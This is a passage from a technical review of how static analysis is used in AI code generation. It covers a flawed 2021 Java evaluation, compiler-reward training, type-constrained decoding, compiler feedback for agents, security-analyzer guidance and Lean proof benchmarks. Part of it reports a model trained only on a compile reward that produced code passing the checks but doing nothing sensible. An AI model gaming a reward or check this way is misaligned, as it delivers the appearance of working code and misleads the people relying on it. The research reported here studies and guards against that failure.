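The most likely explanation is that someone copied some results into the wrong table or reused them. If the transformers' shared figures came from the test with half the evidence, the main table may understate how well they could do with all of it. The `rohanmukh/nsg` repository has instructions for extracting data and training the model, but not for repeating the evaluation.

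### Passing the checks and being right

One of the examples in the paper asks for a method called `reader`, with the comment "read line from file", in a class that already has a `BufferedReader` called `field_5`. The NSG's top result, with shortened type names and added comments, was:

```java
public String reader() {
    String var_9;                       // declared without a value
    try {
        var_9 = field_5.readLine();     // can fail
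    } catch (IOException var_8) {
        var_8.printStackTrace();        // gives the variable no value
    }
    return var_9;
}
```

Mukherjee et al. present this as a success, but it doesn't compile. If `readLine` fails, the `catch` block runs and `var_9` never receives a value. Oracle's Java language specification (*Chapter 16. Definite Assignment*) requires a local variable to have a value on every path to its use. After a `try` statement like this one, a variable counts as assigned only if the `try` block and every `catch` block leave it assigned. Declaring the variable as `String var_9 = null;` would fix the error.

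The transformers didn't do better. Codex passed a `FileReader` to a constructor that doesn't accept one, and GPT-Neo used a field that doesn't exist. Of the four versions, only CodeGPT's would compile, but it returned a blank line without reading anything.

Java's compiler is also stricter than the paper's checks, which don't test whether a method handles exceptions. In the NSG's `connect` method, several operations can throw an `IOException` that the code neither catches nor declares. Even with sensible values in place of the placeholders, three of the seven NSG methods printed in the paper wouldn't compile, nor would four of Codex's seven. These are too few methods to estimate a rate, but they show that a method that passes "all checks" may still not be valid Java.

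Valid code can also be wrong. For a method that should add a string to a list, the NSG wrote, in effect:

```java
if (fp_9.contains(ARG)) {
    fp_9.add(fp_1);
}
```

This code adds the new string only if the list already contains some other, unspecified string. Codex wrote `a.add(b)`, which is correct. When asked to decrypt a message, CodeGPT wrote a method that only called itself with the same arguments. The method has no type errors or undeclared variables, but it would run until the program crashed. Codex's attempt had several type errors, but it used Java's encryption library roughly correctly and was closer to a solution.

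Similarity to the original isn't a reliable guide to correctness either. Mukherjee et al. rejected BLEU, a standard measure of overlap between texts, because it gave CodeGPT's useless `reader` 25.11 and the NSG's version 19.07. But their own API-call measure also favors CodeGPT's version here. The original reads every line and collects the text using `readLine`, `append` and `toString`. Ignoring constructors, CodeGPT's version makes two of these three calls and no others, so it scores 67 percent. The NSG's shares only `readLine` and adds `printStackTrace`, so it scores 25 percent.

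Running code against tests avoids this problem, and researchers were already doing so in 2021. Chen and colleagues tested models on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems with unit tests. With one attempt per problem, the smaller GPT-Neo solved 0.75 percent, the larger one 4.79 percent and Codex 28.81 percent. Their order was reversed on Mukherjee et al.'s static checks, where they scored 65.26, 64.88 and 47.49 percent. This reversal is a strong reason not to treat the static checks as a measure of programming ability. It doesn't prove that Codex wrote better Java, because the languages differed and only the GPT-Neo models were fine-tuned on the Java task.

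*Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart et al., 2021) found a similar gap between well-formed code and working code. Syntax errors became rapidly less common as models improved, but the best model tested, a GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion parameters, still solved only about 4 percent of introductory problems. Mukherjee and colleagues cite this benchmark as evidence of GPT-Neo's strength relative to Codex. But that GPT-Neo was more than twice the size of the largest one they tested, and it had been trained on problems from the benchmark.

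Unit tests would have been awkward for the NSG, because someone would first have had to replace its `ARG` placeholders with real values.

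## How is static analysis used in AI code generation now?

The 2021 model received facts from the static analyzer as input before each choice it made. Researchers have since used static analysis in three other ways: as a reward during training, as a filter on each token the model generates, and as written feedback on its code. These methods require different kinds of access to the model and offer different guarantees.

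| Where the facts enter | What the route needs | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | The model's weights, a compiler and example programs | Nothing about any particular program |
| Token filter | Control over how the model picks tokens, and a checker for unfinished code | A finished program obeys the rules the checker covers |
| Written feedback | A compiler or analyzer, and a model that can revise its code | Nothing in advance, though a final check shows whether the code compiles |

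### Compiler verdicts as a training reward

Three of the six authors of the 2021 paper (Chaudhuri, Reps and Jermaine) later worked on the reward route. Jain, Adiole and colleagues (2023), in *Coarse-Tuning Models of Code with Reinforcement Learning Feedback*, took existing language models and trained them further with a method called RLCF. Reinforcement learning makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely. Here the reward comes from a compiler and a second neural network:

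1. The model receives the beginning of a Java program and writes the rest of one method.
2. A compiler checks the result. If it finds an error, the training program cuts the code off there and gives a reward of −1, so the penalty falls on the choices up to the mistake.
3. If the code compiles, the second network (the discriminator) compares it with the human-written method. The model earns a positive reward if its version looks more like the real one.

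The discriminator is necessary because code can easily compile without solving the task. When asked to print "bust" if three integers added up to at least 22 and "win" otherwise, a model trained only on compiler feedback wrote code that passed every static check but made no sense.

The same problem appears in the results for CodeGen, a 350-million-parameter model. The test used short Java problems with three unit tests each, and the figures are percentages for a single attempt.

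| Extra training | Compiles | Passes the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.68 | 4.54 |
| Ordinary training on Java | 66.18 | 5.20 |
| Reward for compiling only | 72.39 | 3.62 |
| RLCF | 71.82 | 5.08 |

Rewarding the model only for compiling produced the most code that compiled, but less of that code worked than with any other method. RLCF avoided this trade-off, but it raised the test score by only half a point, slightly less than ordinary training on Java did. RLCF did better than ordinary training when the model had 100 attempts per problem, solving 13.40 percent of problems compared with 11.34 percent. It also had a larger advantage with CodeT5, a model about twice as large, raising its first-attempt score from 4.17 to 6.32 percent, while ordinary training raised it to 4.68 percent.

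Jain and colleagues list the 2021 model among methods that worked well in smaller domains such as "restricted Java", while RLCF has the advantage of handling the full language. It uses an existing compiler for the analysis, so nobody has to write a special grammar. But analysis during training was slow, so they used only programs that didn't depend on outside libraries. Nothing prevents the model from making mistakes after training, and more than a quarter of CodeGen's first attempts still failed to compile.

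### Blocking tokens that lead to type errors

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and a sampling program picks one. Constrained decoding restricts which tokens the program can pick. Most earlier versions enforced only a programming language's grammar. But in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) found that syntax caused only 6 percent of compile errors, on average, when six models wrote TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. The other 94 percent came from failed type checks.

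Their filter therefore enforces types. After the sampling program picks a token, a checker determines whether the code so far, plus that token, could still become a well-typed program. If it couldn't, the token's probability drops to zero and the sampling program picks again.

Suppose that `num` holds a number and the model has written `parseInt(num`. The function `parseInt` takes a string, so a comma or closing bracket after `num` would be an error. But the model may write a dot, because the checker searches through types and finds that a number has a `toString` method, which returns a string. An ordinary type checker can't do this because it works on complete programs and would reject any unfinished one.

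Mukherjee and colleagues objected that binding rules can leave a model at a dead end. The search also avoids much of this problem, because this filter accepts a token only if some valid completion remains.

A valid completion can still be unnatural. In one test, CodeLlama tried to use a `sort` operation that didn't exist. The filter steered it to `toString` instead, and the model then wrote a long chain of text conversions without finishing the program. The guarantee applies only to finished programs.

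The filter reduced compile errors by 74.8 percent on a TypeScript version of HumanEval and by 56.0 percent on MBPP, another set of short problems. A perfect syntax filter would have reduced them by 9.0 and 4.8 percent. The share of programs that passed their tests rose much less, by an average of 3.5 percent in relative terms. For Qwen2.5 32B, the strongest of the models at writing new programs, that share rose from 79.6 to 81.8 percent on HumanEval and from 76.3 to 76.6 percent on MBPP.

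For these figures, Mündler and colleagues used the filter only to regenerate programs that had failed to compile without it, because their checker covers only part of TypeScript. Some of the improvement might therefore come from having a second attempt, unless that attempt repeated the random choices of the first.

The main practical obstacle is that the filter must run inside the sampling process, because it has to discard a token and draw another from the model's probabilities before the model continues. Anyone running an open-weight model can set this up, but customers who use a closed model through a company's API usually can't, which excludes many of the strongest models. The method also needs a new checker for each language. The one for part of TypeScript took about 11,000 lines of code, and it made generation 39 percent slower on HumanEval and 52 percent slower on MBPP.

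### Compiler errors as written feedback

Giving the model feedback as text avoids both obstacles. The model writes a program, an ordinary compiler checks it, and the error messages go into the next prompt. Coding agents, which are language models that can run tools, now commonly work this way.

Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi (2026), in *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, measured the effect of the compiler by itself. They gave 699 C programming tasks to 16 models with 135 million to 70 billion parameters. Each model had one attempt without a compiler, or up to five with error messages from the gcc compiler. With feedback, the share of programs that compiled rose by 5.3 to 79.4 percentage points, depending on the model.

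This comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the messages from the benefit of extra attempts. Kjellberg and colleagues also conclude that the feedback didn't change what the programs meant. But they judged meaning by similarity to reference solutions and didn't run tests, so they could have missed programs that resemble a correct solution but give the wrong answer.

Feedback on a finished file also arrives late. By then, the model may have written hundreds of lines that depend on an early mistake. In *Generative Compilation*, Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026) instead check Rust code while the model is still writing it. Rust has unusually strict rules about memory. For example, a program can't change a value while another variable that it will use later still refers to part of that value. Suppose a model has written this much:

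```rust
fn describe(text: &mut String) -> String {
    let first = &text[..4];   // refers to part of text
    text.clear();             // changes text
    let loud = first.         // the model has got this far
```

A compiler would complain only that the code is incomplete. The new method first turns it into a complete program with a tool called a sealor. This keeps the finished lines, reduces the unfinished one to the part that the model has already committed to, and fills the gap with a placeholder that fits any type:

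```rust
fn describe(text: &mut String) -> String {
    let first = &text[..4];
    text.clear();
    &first;
    hole_val()
}
```

The standard Rust compiler can check this version and reports that the code changes `text` while `first` still refers to it. The system translates the message back to the model's own code, stops the model and restarts it with the message in the prompt. The model can then fix the second line by making `first` a separate copy. A token filter could only have blocked the dot after `first`, so the model would have had to continue with another name beginning with those letters, even though the mistake was earlier in the code.

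The sealor takes about 5,000 lines of code because the compiler still does the difficult analysis. Unlike a filter, it is designed never to reject code that the model could still complete correctly, though it may miss some dead ends. A call to an undefined function, for instance, might be fine because the model could define it later. The researchers proved that their sealor never rejects completable code in a small language modelled on Rust, but for Rust itself they rely on the same design and on testing.

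They tested seven models on translating C libraries into Rust and on writing small tools that use recently changed libraries. The table gives the results for the three closed models, which were among the leading models at the time. Each cell lists the percentages with no feedback, with feedback on finished files, and with feedback during writing as well.

| Model | Task | Outputs that pass the tests | Outputs with compile errors |
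|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Translation | 32.0 → 61.0 → 62.3 | 51.8 → 7.5 → 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Changed libraries | 43.3 → 85.0 → 86.7 | 51.7 → 6.7 → 0.0 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | Translation | 35.5 → 61.0 → 61.8 | 46.1 → 3.9 → 1.8 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | Changed libraries | 35.0 → 75.0 → 80.0 | 65.0 → 13.3 → 3.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Translation | 23.7 → 50.4 → 52.2 | 61.4 → 14.0 → 10.5 |
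| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Changed libraries | 26.7 → 78.3 → 80.0 | 68.3 → 16.7 → 13.3 |

Even strong models made many compile errors without feedback, although Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues chose tasks where such errors are frequent. Most of the improvement came from ordinary feedback on finished files. Feedback given before a file was finished added one to five points to the strong models' test scores. It helped some open-weight models more. GLM 5.2, for example, rose from 53.3 to 71.7 percent on the changed libraries. But the smallest model, Qwen 3.5 9B, fell from 48.3 to 41.7 percent on the same task.

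Earlier feedback also saved time because models no longer finished files that were beyond repair. Feedback on finished files added an average of 233 seconds per task, and the combined method added 135.

With the combined method, over 97 percent of Opus 4.8's translations compiled, but only 62 percent passed their tests, so most of the remaining failures were in code that the compiler accepted.

### When the analyzer misses a problem or raises a false alarm

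A type error is a definite violation of a language's rules, but a security analyzer's warning is less conclusive. Security analyzers look for patterns that are often dangerous, such as running user-supplied text as code, so they can miss real flaws and flag safe code.

In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) tested giving a model static analysis warnings while it writes Python. Their system ran the analyzer Semgrep after each line. If Semgrep raised an alert, the system deleted the flagged code, put the warning in a comment or in the prompt, and let the model continue.

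On the SecEvalPlus benchmark, between 62 and 87 percent of the working programs that models wrote without guidance failed a security test. Semgrep and a second analyzer, Bandit, flagged at most 5.6 percent of these insecure programs, so fixing every program they flagged would still have left more than 94 percent insecure.

On another benchmark, BaxBench, models followed a static analyzer's advice when they should have ignored it. The tasks required a web server to accept connections from outside its own container, but a Semgrep rule warns against the setting that allows this. The prompt told the models to follow a recommendation only if it didn't conflict with the task. In 79 of 83 cases where the program the model wrote without guidance had worked, the model still removed the required setting.

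The study covered only two Qwen2.5 models and DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, so stronger models may handle conflicting warnings better. How often the models followed warnings also varied by rule. Many of the tasks called for web requests, and DeepSeek kept these requests in about half of the cases where Semgrep flagged them.

The warnings did help on RiskyPy, a benchmark of tasks chosen because analyzers tend to flag their solutions. Including warnings in the prompt raised DeepSeek's share of working and secure programs from 52.5 to 64.4 percent. Asking the model to criticize and revise its own code without an analyzer achieved 63.5 percent but used about ten times as many tokens, so the analyzer's main benefit in this case was reducing token use.

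Lunghi and colleagues also found that an analyzer is a poor tool for evaluating code that it helped generate. In all 12 of their comparisons between guided and unguided models on RiskyPy, guidance significantly increased the share of working programs that neither analyzer flagged, but an independent judge of security found a significant improvement in only two. A similar concern applies to the static checks in the 2021 evaluation.

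### From type checks to proofs

Chaudhuri's later work includes formal verification, which can establish much more than a type check. For example, the 2021 model's faulty method for adding a string to a list had correct types. A specification could require that the list afterwards contains the new string and everything it held before. The faulty method would fail verification against this specification.

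A type check establishes a fixed set of properties for every run of a program. Tests examine what the program does, but only on some inputs. A proof covers every input and any property that someone can state precisely. Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) write in *Vero* that a proof rules out every class of bug that the specification captures.

Much of this work uses Lean, a programming language in which people can also write proofs. A specification in Lean can itself be a type, so Lean's type checker can check a proof however a language model produced it. A main reason to use Lean, according to *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026), is that a small, well-examined kernel makes the final check, so an unpredictable model can't get a false proof accepted.

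Chaudhuri helped to create a benchmark for this kind of programming. Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *CLEVER*, adapted 161 of the 164 HumanEval problems to Lean. A model reads a description in English and has to complete two tasks:

- write a formal specification, and prove that it is equivalent to a hidden one written by a person
- write a program, and prove that it satisfies the hidden specification

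Thakur and colleagues included the first task because a proof is of little use if the specification misstates what the user wanted. They did not count passing tests as success, because test cases "offer only partial coverage and cannot guarantee semantic soundness". They also wrote the specifications so that a model couldn't copy a solution out of them. The effort that verification takes motivated their work. The developers of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, reportedly needed more than 20 person-years. In 2025, the best systems they tested completed both tasks for only one of the 161 problems.

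Scores have since risen sharply. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tested agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. The best result by CLEVER's own criterion was 59 of 161, but much of the shortfall came from the benchmark. The agents found apparent errors in 80 of the 161 human-written specifications, and CLEVER's developers accepted every finding. In 15 cases, the specification had "P and Q" where it needed "if P, then Q".

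Sosso and colleagues therefore also let the agents prove their programs correct against their own specifications. Claude succeeded on 151 of the 157 problems that had no other defects (96.2 percent). This result is less reliable because the agents themselves judged whether a specification was a valid reading of the English description, although the researchers inspected Claude's work.

The audit also shows that a proof can't establish that the specification itself is right. Claude proved programs correct against 34 of the faulty specifications. Lean correctly accepted these proofs, but they showed only that the programs met the specifications as written.

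Writing proofs for short programs is becoming less of an obstacle. In *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification*, Yao, Holzer and colleagues (2026) gave their system the specifications and programs, so it only had to write the proofs. It solved up to 100 percent of the tasks on single-function benchmarks, including CLEVER. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) settled all 189 tasks in a similar benchmark, VERINA, by proving or disproving each statement. They then built harder tasks from Rust programs, where proofs must also handle details such as numbers too large for their type. Their system proved 1,054 of 2,000 statements, with a limit of 30 minutes for each.

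Larger software is harder still. The Vero benchmark contains 43 projects with several modules each, and an agent has to write both the code and the proofs. The best agent that Ye and colleagues tested in August 2026 fully solved 27 of them. On the unsolved projects, agents tended to work on each specification separately instead of building the shared library of smaller results they needed. Changing one function could also break proofs elsewhere. In October, a system by Yao and colleagues solved 60.5 percent of Vero's proof-only tasks, in which the code already exists.
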